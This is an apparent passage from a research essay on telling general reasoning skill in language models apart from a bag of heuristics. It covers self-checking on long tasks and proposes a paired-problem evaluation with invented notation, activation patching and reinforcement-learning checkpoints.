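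The habits would not need to be very reliable if the model could check its work. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 0.004% of the time. If it caught and repaired 99% of its mistakes, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A model could therefore succeed at long tasks by using a bag of heuristics to propose steps, if the checks are good. The checks could also be heuristics, or they could come from outside the model, as when it runs a program and reads the error message.

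Long tasks are a poor test of generality in one respect, since a model can score well despite making many bad choices. The Tower of Hanoi has the opposite problem, because a model can score poorly even if its method is right 99% of the time. Researchers could avoid both problems by giving a model a correct partial solution and scoring only its next step. They would use pairs of problems with the same structure, one in a familiar setting such as school algebra and the other in an invented notation that the prompt explains.

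A model with a general skill should choose about equally well in both settings, once researchers have confirmed that it understands the notation. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics should do much worse in the invented one. Patching could show whether the same components make the choice in both settings. Repeating the test on checkpoints from a long reinforcement learning run would show whether the gap shrinks with training, as it should if habits for separate kinds of problem are consolidating into one way of choosing.
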